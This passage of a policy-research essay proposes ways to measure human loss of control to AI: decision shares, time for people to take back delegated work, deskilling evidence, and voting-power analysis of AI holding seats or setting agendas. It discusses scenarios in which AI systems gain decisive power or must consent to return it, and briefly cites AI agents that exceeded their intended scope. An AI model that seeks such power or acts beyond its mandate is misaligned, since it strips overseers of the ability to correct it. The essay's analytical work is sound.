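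Most of these indicators are not shares of decisions, and there is no common unit for adding them up. If AI wrote half of a country's songs and made a tenth of its corporate decisions, saying that the country had lost 30% of its control would be meaningless. The indicators are more useful side by side, because an average over all decisions would hide how changes in one area affect another. Kulveit and colleagues are particularly interested in these effects, for example through AI's part in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power.

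A national estimate of this share requires a count of all consequential decisions. Anthropic can count tool calls because its computers process them, but most consequential decisions in an economy are not recorded in any common system. Governments could start by counting their own decisions. A public register could list, for each kind of decision, how many an agency made, how many a person reviewed and how many the reviewer changed. A register that only named the AI systems in use would not provide these totals. Measuring the quality of the reviews would still require planting errors for reviewers to find, because a reviewer who changes nothing may be careless or may be checking a very good system.

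### Whether delegating a decision is a loss

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "humans delegating key decisions to AI systems" in its description of lost human agency. But delegation can also give people more control over their lives. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't separate delegation that reduces people's control from delegation that doesn't. If everyone has AI write their code, it argues, people have not necessarily lost anything important and may be getting a lot of valuable work done. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that AI advice can also reach people who can't afford a professional. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer and lets an AI system handle a dispute with the landlord may have more influence over the result than before, yet the AI's decisions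 would raise the share made without effective human oversight.

Anthropic's coding data give the objection some support. Each instruction from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Expert sessions also reached verified success more than twice as often. Expertise may well explain both differences, so the data don't show that delegating more makes people succeed. But the people who delegate the most can be the ones who know best what they want, so a measure that treated the experts as having lost the most control would be misleading.

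Kulveit and colleagues list this difficulty as an open research question. The blog post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given job as well as measuring how much they use it. Interviews could show whether people feel able to refuse or redirect the AI's work, but the answers would be hard to turn into weights.

A better reply is that only some decisions set direction, so the measure should concentrate on those and largely ignore the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people constantly delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Programmers already seem to do this. They keep most of the planning for themselves and reject a plan about 13 times as often as a single action.

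Pistillo and colleagues draw a similar line for AI research, separating doing and reviewing the work from two kinds of decision-making. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps that would be serious or hard to undo if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They say companies have handed AI less of this decision-making than of the other work, and that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential choices. They want companies to publish a list of decisions reserved for humans, disclose any that an AI system made anyway, and plant flawed proposals to see whether the people in charge override them.

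For the benefits agency, the list might contain 40 decisions a year, such as who is eligible, which cases go to a caseworker and whether to keep the AI system. If officials make all 40 with proper understanding, the unsupervised share of direction-setting decisions is zero, while the share for individual cases remains 94%. Reporting the two shares separately is more informative than combining them, which would require another arbitrary weight. Each of the 40 decisions would have to count 25,000 times as much as an ordinary case for the list to matter as much as the million cases.

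One weakness of the reply is that small decisions can add up to a change of direction. Suppose the AI reads "available for work" a little more strictly than caseworkers used to, and refuses a few thousand more claims a year. This changes the agency's policy, even though none of the 40 decisions did. An AI system can also influence those 40 decisions by choosing which options officials see. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a broader version of the problem, in which each transfer of decisions may be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

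AI executives argued over the same distinction in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

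Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said an Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern society, and called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples of tasks AI might complete, and said that more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives.

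The comparison with cars supports Amodei's distinction better than it supports handing over authority. A passenger gives up thousands of decisions about steering and braking but still chooses the destination. Better driving is a reason to give up the steering, but it has no bearing on who should choose the destination. Axios also quotes Amodei as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. That position makes sense only if control has some value apart from its results.

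If the distinction between tasks and governing holds, the measure should give nearly all its weight to governing and little or none to tasks. But some work is both. Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, yet he also wants to limit how far AI can build its own successors without adequate human supervision, and much of that work is writing software. The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the distinction, arguing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that replacing people with machines is itself undemocratic because nobody voted for it. On that view, the choice to delegate is one of the most consequential decisions, and a count of the decisions AI systems make afterwards would omit it.

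Keeping humans in charge of government would not guarantee a low share of decisions made without effective oversight either. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Ministers might then still sign every law, but if they could not tell a good law from a bad one, their oversight would be almost entirely ineffective.

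Under Amodei's distinction, the benefits agency's 800,000 decisions could fall inside or outside the count. Settling a claim is a task that an AI system can complete from beginning to end, but it is also the state deciding whether a citizen can pay the rent. Anyone who uses the distinction has to say which description determines whether to include these decisions.

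## Whether delegated functions can be taken back

On one view, delegation is a loss of control only when people can't undo it. Who settles the agency's 800,000 claims would matter less if caseworkers could start settling them again next month. Similarly, a shopkeeper who hands the accounts to a bookkeeper still controls them, because the shopkeeper can replace the bookkeeper. The unsupervised share rises by the same amount whether or not people can undo the delegation.

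The view rightly doesn't count helpful delegation as a loss of control. A tenant whose AI system conducts a dispute with the landlord still has control if the tenant can take over the correspondence at any point. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, requires that teams be able to reassign delegated work to humans "without friction or stigma". Its rationale is that organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more, so moving work back has to be routine.

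Reversibility adds to the other measures by indicating roughly how long a mistaken delegation would last once people had decided to end it. But it can't be the only measure. If the AI wrongly stops 5,000 people's rent money this year, being able to replace the AI next year won't help them pay this year's rent. Reversibility also doesn't help an agency that hasn't noticed anything wrong.

### Undoing an action and taking back a function

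In its study of tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer.

Even for single actions, this figure is only partly reassuring. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the chance for a typical run. Reversible actions also stay in effect if nobody notices them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and AI agents, adds that an operation can be undone only if its designers arranged to keep what is needed to reverse it. Product makers can't add undo afterwards.

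The same work found few controls between letting an agent run and shutting it off. When an AI feature in the design program Figma did more than it was meant to, the company disabled the whole feature. Users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police entering an apartment. If switching a system off is the only remedy, people need another way to do its work.

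The 0.8% figure is almost no help in judging whether delegated functions can be taken back, because Anthropic examined tool calls one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined. A company's software might consist entirely of edits that any engineer could revert, while the company no longer employs an engineer who understands it. The benefits agency could reverse nearly any of its million decisions on appeal and still need years to take the work back. People may also be able to take back a function even when its individual actions can't be undone. A surgeon can't undo a robot's incision but may be able to do the next operation by hand.

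### Time to human takeover

Three quantities describe how hard it would be to take back a function. The first, time to human takeover, runs from the decision to take the function back until people do all of the work to a stated standard. The second is the cost of reaching that point, and the third is the share of the service that people keep running in the meantime.

Suppose the benefits agency switches its AI off. Its 100 caseworkers settle two cases an hour and work 1,600 hours a year, so they can settle 320,000 of the 1,000,000 cases, or 32%. The full load needs 313 caseworkers. If the agency can train 60 recruits a year, finding the other 213 takes about three and a half years. In symbols, the share of the load that people can carry after t years is

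S(t) = (N + rt) × q / D,

where N is the number of caseworkers at the start, r is the number of recruits trained each year, q is the number of cases one caseworker settles in a year (3,200), and D is the number of cases that arrive in a year. Takeover is complete when S reaches 1.

Assuming each caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the extra staff would eventually cost about $17 million a year. About 1.2 million cases, more than a year's work, would pile up before the agency was fully staffed. The caseworkers could take the 20,000 withdrawals first. If each withdrawal counts 50 times as much as any other case, they would then maintain 66% of the service by weight.

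The agency could instead leave the AI running and move cases over as recruits finished their training. That would take just as long, but nobody would go without a decision. The agency couldn't do this if the AI had failed or its supplier had withdrawn it.

The answer is sensitive to assumptions about the staff:

| Assumption | Share covered at once | Time to full human operation |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 3.5 years |
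| Caseworkers are out of practice and settle 1.5 cases an hour | 24% | 5.3 years |
| A tenth of the caseworkers leave each year | 32% | 5.5 years |
| A fifth of the caseworkers leave each year | 32% | Never |

In the last row, the workforce stops growing at 300 because 60 people then leave each year and 60 arrive. Training 120 recruits a year would cut the time to under three years, so the "never" in that row depends on the training budget.

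Time and money both have a true zero, which makes them better suited to a risk model than a score from 1 to 10. They are harder to add up. Two agencies that each need three and a half years could recover side by side only if they weren't competing for the same recruits. Some functions also have no human version to go back to. No bank ever employed people to check every card payment for fraud within a second, so taking that work back would mean using older software or accepting slower payments. (Apollo Research's persistence axis, which grades how hard it is to stop a harm, measures something else. The agency could stop its AI in a minute.)

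### What governments and bank regulators already grade

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorts federal departments' automated decisions into four impact levels. The effects of a Level I decision are usually reversible and brief. At Level II they are likely to be reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV irreversible and perpetual. Departments determine the level with a questionnaire that covers reversibility and duration among many other things. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan or backup in case the system is unavailable.

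The levels describe how a decision affects the person who receives it, not how hard it would be for the department to resume making such decisions itself, although the requirement for a contingency plan is relevant to that difficulty. They are also ranked grades, so averaging them isn't meaningful.

Bank regulators come closer to setting a limit on takeover time. British banks must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which includes the longest disruption they could tolerate. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible circumstances. If the benefits agency had a tolerance of two weeks and had to do without AI, it would exceed the tolerance by more than three years. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to prepare and test exit plans for outside IT services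 that support critical functions. But a bank can leave one supplier by moving to another, and a bank that replaces one company's AI with a competitor's is still just as dependent on AI.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) would apply this kind of rule to AI. It counts a human alternative as a fallback only if staff can still do the work without AI and practise doing it. If a firm has closed down its manual process or let it deteriorate, the paper calls the fallback "fictional", even if the firm's records list one. By that standard, the agency has a real fallback for about a third of its work.

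*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy institute, recommends that organisations routinely benchmark their "reversibility capacity". This is their ability to restore human decision-making if the loss of human agency accelerated. Keeping this capacity would require maintaining expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. Time to takeover would be one way to quantify it.

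### Whether people lose the skill

The agency's figure of three and a half years depends on its caseworkers still being able to settle two cases an hour. The best evidence on whether people keep such skills comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Because hospitals record how often each doctor finds adenomas, researchers can check whether that rate changes when the AI is off.

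In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates.

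The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the fall could reflect the season, a different mix of patients or some other change over time. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also noted that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials comparing doctors' performance with and without AI may have exaggerated its benefit.

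One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), questions whether a decline would be a bad thing. It distinguishes automation bias, in which a doctor defers to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong, from skill reallocation, in which doctors get less practice at whatever a tool reliably does for them and turn their attention to other tasks. For example, doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may give more attention to inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised the same argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and answered that an AI system left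 unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

Later studies have mostly not found the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

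| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. But the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

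Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline might therefore be temporary. If so, taking a function back would be easier, because it depends on how people perform after the AI is gone.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, complicates this explanation. It followed doctors for three years while they worked both with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did, and found no decline. But in *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues write that the studies differ too much in length, participants and method for a definitive conclusion. Training with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found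 that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who learned without it, but the study had only six doctors.

During the few months or years that they used AI, all of these doctors still steered the instrument, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI highlighted areas on the screen. By contrast, if an agency lets AI settle most of its claims for a decade, many of its staff will never have settled a claim like those. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper about what remains after organisations abandon AI systems, warns that removing the system does not bring back the people who knew the work, their unwritten knowledge or their confidence in their own judgement. This is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies don't test it.

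### The argument for a point of no return

So far the agency's problem is time and money. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that society's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Together, their case and RAND's depend on lost skills, the cost of removing AI, people's loss of standing, and the possibility that AI systems would have to agree to give power back.

Skills can disappear before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that AI will soon have, which will make the switch to AI more necessary. Someone who expects software to draft all contracts in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to draft them.

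The loss may also spread beyond the people who use AI. In Acemoglu's (2026) model, good decisions need both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work out their own problems add a little to the shared knowledge. When AI supplies the answers, they no longer have a reason to make that effort, so each decision may improve while the shared knowledge shrinks. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI does more harm than good.

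Skill is harder to rebuild when less of it is left. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability on the assumptions that people forget what they don't practise and that learning requires some existing capability. A group with almost no skill therefore recovers extremely slowly. Suppose only experienced caseworkers at the benefits agency can train recruits, so that the workforce can at most double each year. Starting with 100 caseworkers, the agency could reach 313 in under two years. Starting with ten would take about five years, and starting with none would be impossible without outside help. Park and colleagues calibrated their model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. The model has a critical threshold, but this follows from its equations, and they did not observe a profession crossing it.

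The second reason is cost. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human capacity by normal means. Past that point, rebuilding would take so much money for so long that every institution would choose to keep its existing AI systems instead. The paper leaves the location of the threshold as a research question but predicts that it will move with the speed of AI progress and the depth of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm or country that went back to human labour would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't.

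Even a country that could afford to rebuild might not do so if the people who wanted it had lost their influence. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which gives them leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens because it taxes them less. Strikes would also lose their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people.

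RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives the last reason. In the end state of his and Moon's model, AI systems are in control and would have to decide to hand power back. This would make the loss hard to reverse, but it can't explain how people lost control, because they have already lost it if they need an AI system's consent to take power back.

If lost skills and high costs are the only obstacles, a delegated function can usually be taken back, but slowly. Countries do train doctors and engineers from small beginnings by funding the work over decades. The argument that functions cannot be taken back is much stronger when people have also lost standing, because rebuilding then requires years of spending by a government that no longer depends on the people asking for it.

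Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out how people would fight back. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers won rules on AI by striking in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", since Europe, China and the United States are regulating AI differently and adopting it at different speeds. He wants scenarios to specify the social mechanisms that would push events one way or another.

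This demand is fair, because a model that includes only the forces pushing towards delegation will produce a point of no return whether or not the world has one. Jedlička's examples are only partly reassuring, though. By his own account the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Jedlička thinks they give it too little attention, but he accepts that governments could suppress resistance and that people could lose control permanently. The two sides disagree largely about whether people would resist while they still had the leverage to succeed.

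Time to takeover doesn't capture that leverage. It is measured from the decision to take a function back, so it assumes that somebody can make that decision and have others carry it out. Records of actual reversals would help. *HAIF* calls for teams to keep a register of what they have delegated and why. If organisations also recorded each attempt to move work back to people, how long it took and, if it failed, why, researchers could check whether reversals were becoming rarer or slower as delegation grew.

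### What a drill can show

An organisation can test some of this by deliberately switching its AI off. In a one-week drill at the benefits agency, about 19,200 cases would arrive and the caseworkers should settle about 6,200. If they settled only 4,600, their rate would be 1.5 cases an hour, and the estimated time for staff to take over all the work would rise from three and a half years to more than five. The drill would also reveal practical obstacles, such as a rule that exists only in the AI's settings or a database that staff no longer have permission to open.

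Speed is easier to test than quality. A short drill would miss a small drop in accuracy, since even the 1,443 colonoscopies in the Polish study were too few to show whether detection had fallen by two percentage points or by ten. Regular practice without the AI would give better data and also maintain the skill being measured. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI disabled and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

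*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) examines whether insurance could reward firms for preserving human skill, and concludes that selling more cover for AI liability would not help buyers tell which firms had preserved it. Insurers would have to inspect how people actually work with the AI. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that responsibility should return fully to a person only after a demonstration that the person's capacity has been restored. Otherwise an official could take the blame for work that years of delegation had left them unable to do.

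A week without AI is little evidence of how the three and a half years that follow would go. The agency would still be guessing that it could recruit and train 60 people a year, and it probably couldn't if every agency in the country gave up AI at once. Caseworkers may also work at a pace for five days that they couldn't sustain for a year. A drill depends on managers having the authority to order it and the AI's supplier cooperating, so it can't show what would happen if managers had lost that authority or the supplier refused.

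## How concentrated the power to decide is

On this view, people lose control as the power to decide passes to fewer of them, or to AI systems. Suppose any three of the five officials on the benefits agency's board can vote to switch the AI off. If the AI gained votes on that board, the caseworkers might never get the chance to take the work back, even if they were able to do it.

### The RAND model

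Moon and Boudreaux built their model to track this shift. They took it from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle an outcome whatever the others want. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a coalition decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, and simply decisive if this holds for every pair of options.

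On the agency's five-member board, any three or more officials form a decisive coalition. Only the ten possible groups of three are minimal, meaning that they would stop being decisive if anyone left.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the smallest ones have, and who those members are. They also identify three ways AI could reduce human agency, any of which could happen on the board. Two officials might retire and not be replaced, so that any two of the remaining three can decide (human disenfranchisement). The AI system might take over the empty seats (AI enfranchisement). Or it might choose which proposals reach the board without ever voting (agenda control).

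Boudreaux told RAND that he wants to follow trends because each step may look sensible on its own. These trends include how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux present this state as a fixed reference point for judging how far the erosion has gone.

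### What Arrow's theorem implies about the end state

The idea of a decisive coalition comes from the proof of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. Arrow wanted a rule that works whatever the individual rankings are, always produces a consistent ranking, and respects unanimous preferences. He also wanted the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. In a finite group, every rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, one person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

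An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) helps to show why. Three people rank three plans:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose persons 1 and 3 form a decisive coalition, and so do persons 1 and 2. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C. The group then ranks A above B and B above C, so to be consistent it must rank A above C, even though only person 1 prefers A to C. Because the group may look only at how people rank A and C, person 1 wins that comparison against the other two whatever anyone thinks of B. A further step extends this to every comparison, so the overlap between the two decisive coalitions, person 1, is also decisive.

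Repeating the argument shrinks the coalitions until one person is left. In *Arrow’s Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, Eastaugh presents Kirman and Sondermann's general result that, under Arrow's conditions, the decisive coalitions in a finite group are exactly those that contain the dictator. Majority voting avoids having a dictator by giving up consistency. Among the three people, the majority prefers A to B and B to C, but two of the three prefer C to A.

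Arrow's theorem makes RAND's end state harder to interpret. Any rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions starts in the end state, with a coalition of one, even if no AI system is involved. Distance from the end state is informative only for rules that break one of the conditions, such as majority voting.

The end state does not require a dictator either. The encyclopedia describes a result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who relaxed the demand for consistency so that it covered only strict preferences, not ties. The rules this allows are what he called liberum veto oligarchies, in which the group adopts whatever all the oligarchs prefer and never adopts a preference that any oligarch opposes. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes that oligarchies also result if the group may leave some options unranked. The oligarchs together are the only minimal decisive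 coalition, which fits RAND's description of the end state.

But the oligarchs could include everyone on the agency's board. If decisions had to be unanimous, the only minimal coalition would be all five officials, each with a veto. They might struggle to get anything done, but they would not have lost power to an AI system or to one another. The number of minimal coalitions therefore means little unless we also know their size and membership.

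### Giving an AI system votes

Vote shares are a poor measure of power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three are equally powerful.

Voting power indices try to do better by examining every possible coalition. The Penrose-Banzhaf index counts a participant's swings, which are the combinations of other participants that would lose without this one and win with it:

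power of participant i = (number of swings for i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

With n participants, the others' votes can combine in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. A participant's swings are the combinations in which its vote decides the outcome. Dividing its swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the chance that it decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Dividing its swings by the sum of all participants' swings gives its share of the total power.

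In the Shapley-Shubik index, participants join a coalition one at a time, and a participant's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which they turn a losing coalition into a winning one. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) proposes a third index, which describes the whole group. A group's power to act is the fraction of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal.

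Suppose the AI system takes over two of the five seats on the agency's board, and a decision still takes three votes. The AI and any one official can now decide together. The three remaining officials can decide without the AI only if they all agree.

Those officials can form eight combinations, from none of them to all three. The AI has a swing in the six combinations that contain one or two officials. Each official has two swings, one by joining only the AI and one by joining only the other two officials. The AI therefore has six of the 12 swings, or 50% of the power, with 40% of the votes.

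The agency then gives the AI a third vote, so a majority is now four votes out of six. The AI has a swing in all seven combinations that include at least one official. Each official has one swing, when they are the only official to join the AI. The AI's share of the power rises to 70%. It also has a veto, because the officials' three votes can no longer pass anything, including a motion to take the AI's votes away.

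| | Five officials | AI has 2 of 5 votes | AI has 3 of 6 votes | One official decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Members in the smallest decisive coalition | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimal coalitions | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimal coalitions without the AI | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI's share of Penrose-Banzhaf power | 0% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| AI's share of Shapley-Shubik power | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
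| Chance that a given official's vote decides | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Board's power to act | 50% | 50% | 44% | 50% |

The most important change is the disappearance of the last coalition made up only of people. This shows up in the coalitions' membership but not in the size of the smallest one, which is two both before and after the AI's third vote. The change also happens on a definite date, so for bodies with written rules this measure has a natural threshold, whereas legislators had to choose the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

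Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. But a rule requiring a human in every decisive coalition would be met even when the AI has three votes, because every such coalition still includes at least one official. A better rule would require that people be able to decide without the AI.

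An arrangement like this could also keep itself in place. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies rules that a group can use to vote on replacing the rule itself. It calls a rule a quasi-dictatorship if one participant has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything. The board on which the AI has three votes is an example. The paper proves that dictatorships and quasi-dictatorships are self-maintaining under certain assumptions, including a pessimistic one about how voters judge a change. So people could find it hard to take power back even if the caseworkers had kept all their skills and the money was available.

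### What a share of power leaves out

An index that reports only shares can miss a loss of power that affects everyone. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, point out that the Shapley-Shubik index gives each member of an n-person committee a score of 1/n whether it decides by majority or unanimously. Each member of the five-official board therefore scores 20% under both rules. But switching from majority voting to unanimity would reduce the chance that a given official's vote decides the outcome from 37.5% to about 6%, and the board's power to act from 50% to 3%.

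Coleman found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it almost unable to act, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. A resolution now needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If no member abstains, 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions (2.6%) can pass a resolution.

Felsenthal and Machover also argue that researchers have long confused influence over outcomes with a share in a prize. Shares in a prize add up to the whole prize, but influence need not add up to any fixed total. The AI's 70% of the power therefore doesn't mean that it settles 70% of the questions. If everyone on that board voted at random, the AI would be on the winning side about 94% of the time and each official about 56%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because several members can win the same vote. Entering 70% in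 a risk model as the amount of control people had lost would therefore confuse influence with a share in a prize.

The calculations also assume that members vote independently and are as likely to vote yes as no. Napel notes that this excludes common biases. The assumption is particularly doubtful when all the members consult the same AI system. Suppose the five officials hold all the votes, and each independently follows the AI's advice 80% of the time and votes against it otherwise. The board's decision will match the advice 94% of the time, but the AI's power will be zero on every index because it has no vote.

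If an agency's decisions match an AI system's recommendations, that doesn't prove the system has power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that includes Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts those of whoever is sitting nearest. Zelig and his neighbor always form a majority, so he wins every vote. That makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only copies his neighbor. Similarly, an AI system that predicted what officials wanted and recommended it would have the same record as one whose advice determined their decisions. The agency could distinguish the two by randomly varying the advice in low-stakes cases and checking whether the decisions changed with it.

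### Choosing what people vote on

Controlling the agenda can be just as effective, even without a vote. In the example of the three people and three plans, suppose the people vote between two plans first, then between the winner and the third. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. The plan held back until the end always wins, so an AI system that set the order could secure any of the three while each person voted as they wished.

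Boudreaux is more concerned about options that people never see. A city council might receive 40 bids to run its buses and ask an AI system for a shortlist of three. A majority of councillors can decide among those three, but the AI alone has already chosen each of them over the other 37. An analyst who looked only at the final vote would miss this and find that people had all the power. Decisive coalitions can represent the AI's role if the analyst includes the rejected bids among the options, but it is difficult to get a list of what the system left out.

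The council could test the shortlist by reading a random sample of the rejected bids and counting how often it would have preferred one to the winner. If this almost never happened, the AI would mainly have saved the councillors some reading. If it happened often, the AI would have made part of the decision for them. It also matters whether any councillor can put a rejected bid back on the list, because the AI's filter isn't decisive if people can override it.

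Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) would object to an AI's shortlist even if it gave the right result. They accept that AI agents can help solve democracy's problems, but argue that agenda-setting, the forming of a common will and the final choice cannot be outsourced without undermining what makes them worthwhile. This is persuasive for what a parliament should debate, but less so for bus contracts. Elected representatives never saw every option even before AI, because civil servants and committee chairs drew up shortlists for them. Any measure of agenda control therefore has to compare the AI with those civil servants and chairs.

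### When many agencies rely on one model

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 0.1 if ten firms have equal shares. US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18 (1,800 when shares are expressed as percentages).

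The same sum works for decisions, but the result depends on whom the analyst counts as the decider. Suppose 50 benefits agencies each decide 2% of a country's claims. The index is 50 × 0.02², or 0.02, which looks very dispersed. Now suppose 40 of them let the same AI model decide their claims, and the other ten each use a different model. If the analyst counts each model as a decider, the index is 0.8² + 10 × 0.02², or about 0.64, which is as concentrated as having about 1.6 equal-sized deciders.

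This matters to a risk model even if the shared model is no more likely to fail than each of 40 separate ones. Suppose each agency's system has a 2% chance a year of developing a serious fault. The expected number of faulty agencies is 0.8 a year whether the 40 agencies use separate models or share one. But the chance of five or more faulty agencies in the same year is about 0.1% with separate models whose faults are independent, and 2% with a shared model, because a fault in it affects all 40. The average loss is the same, but the exceedance curve shows a much higher chance of a large loss.

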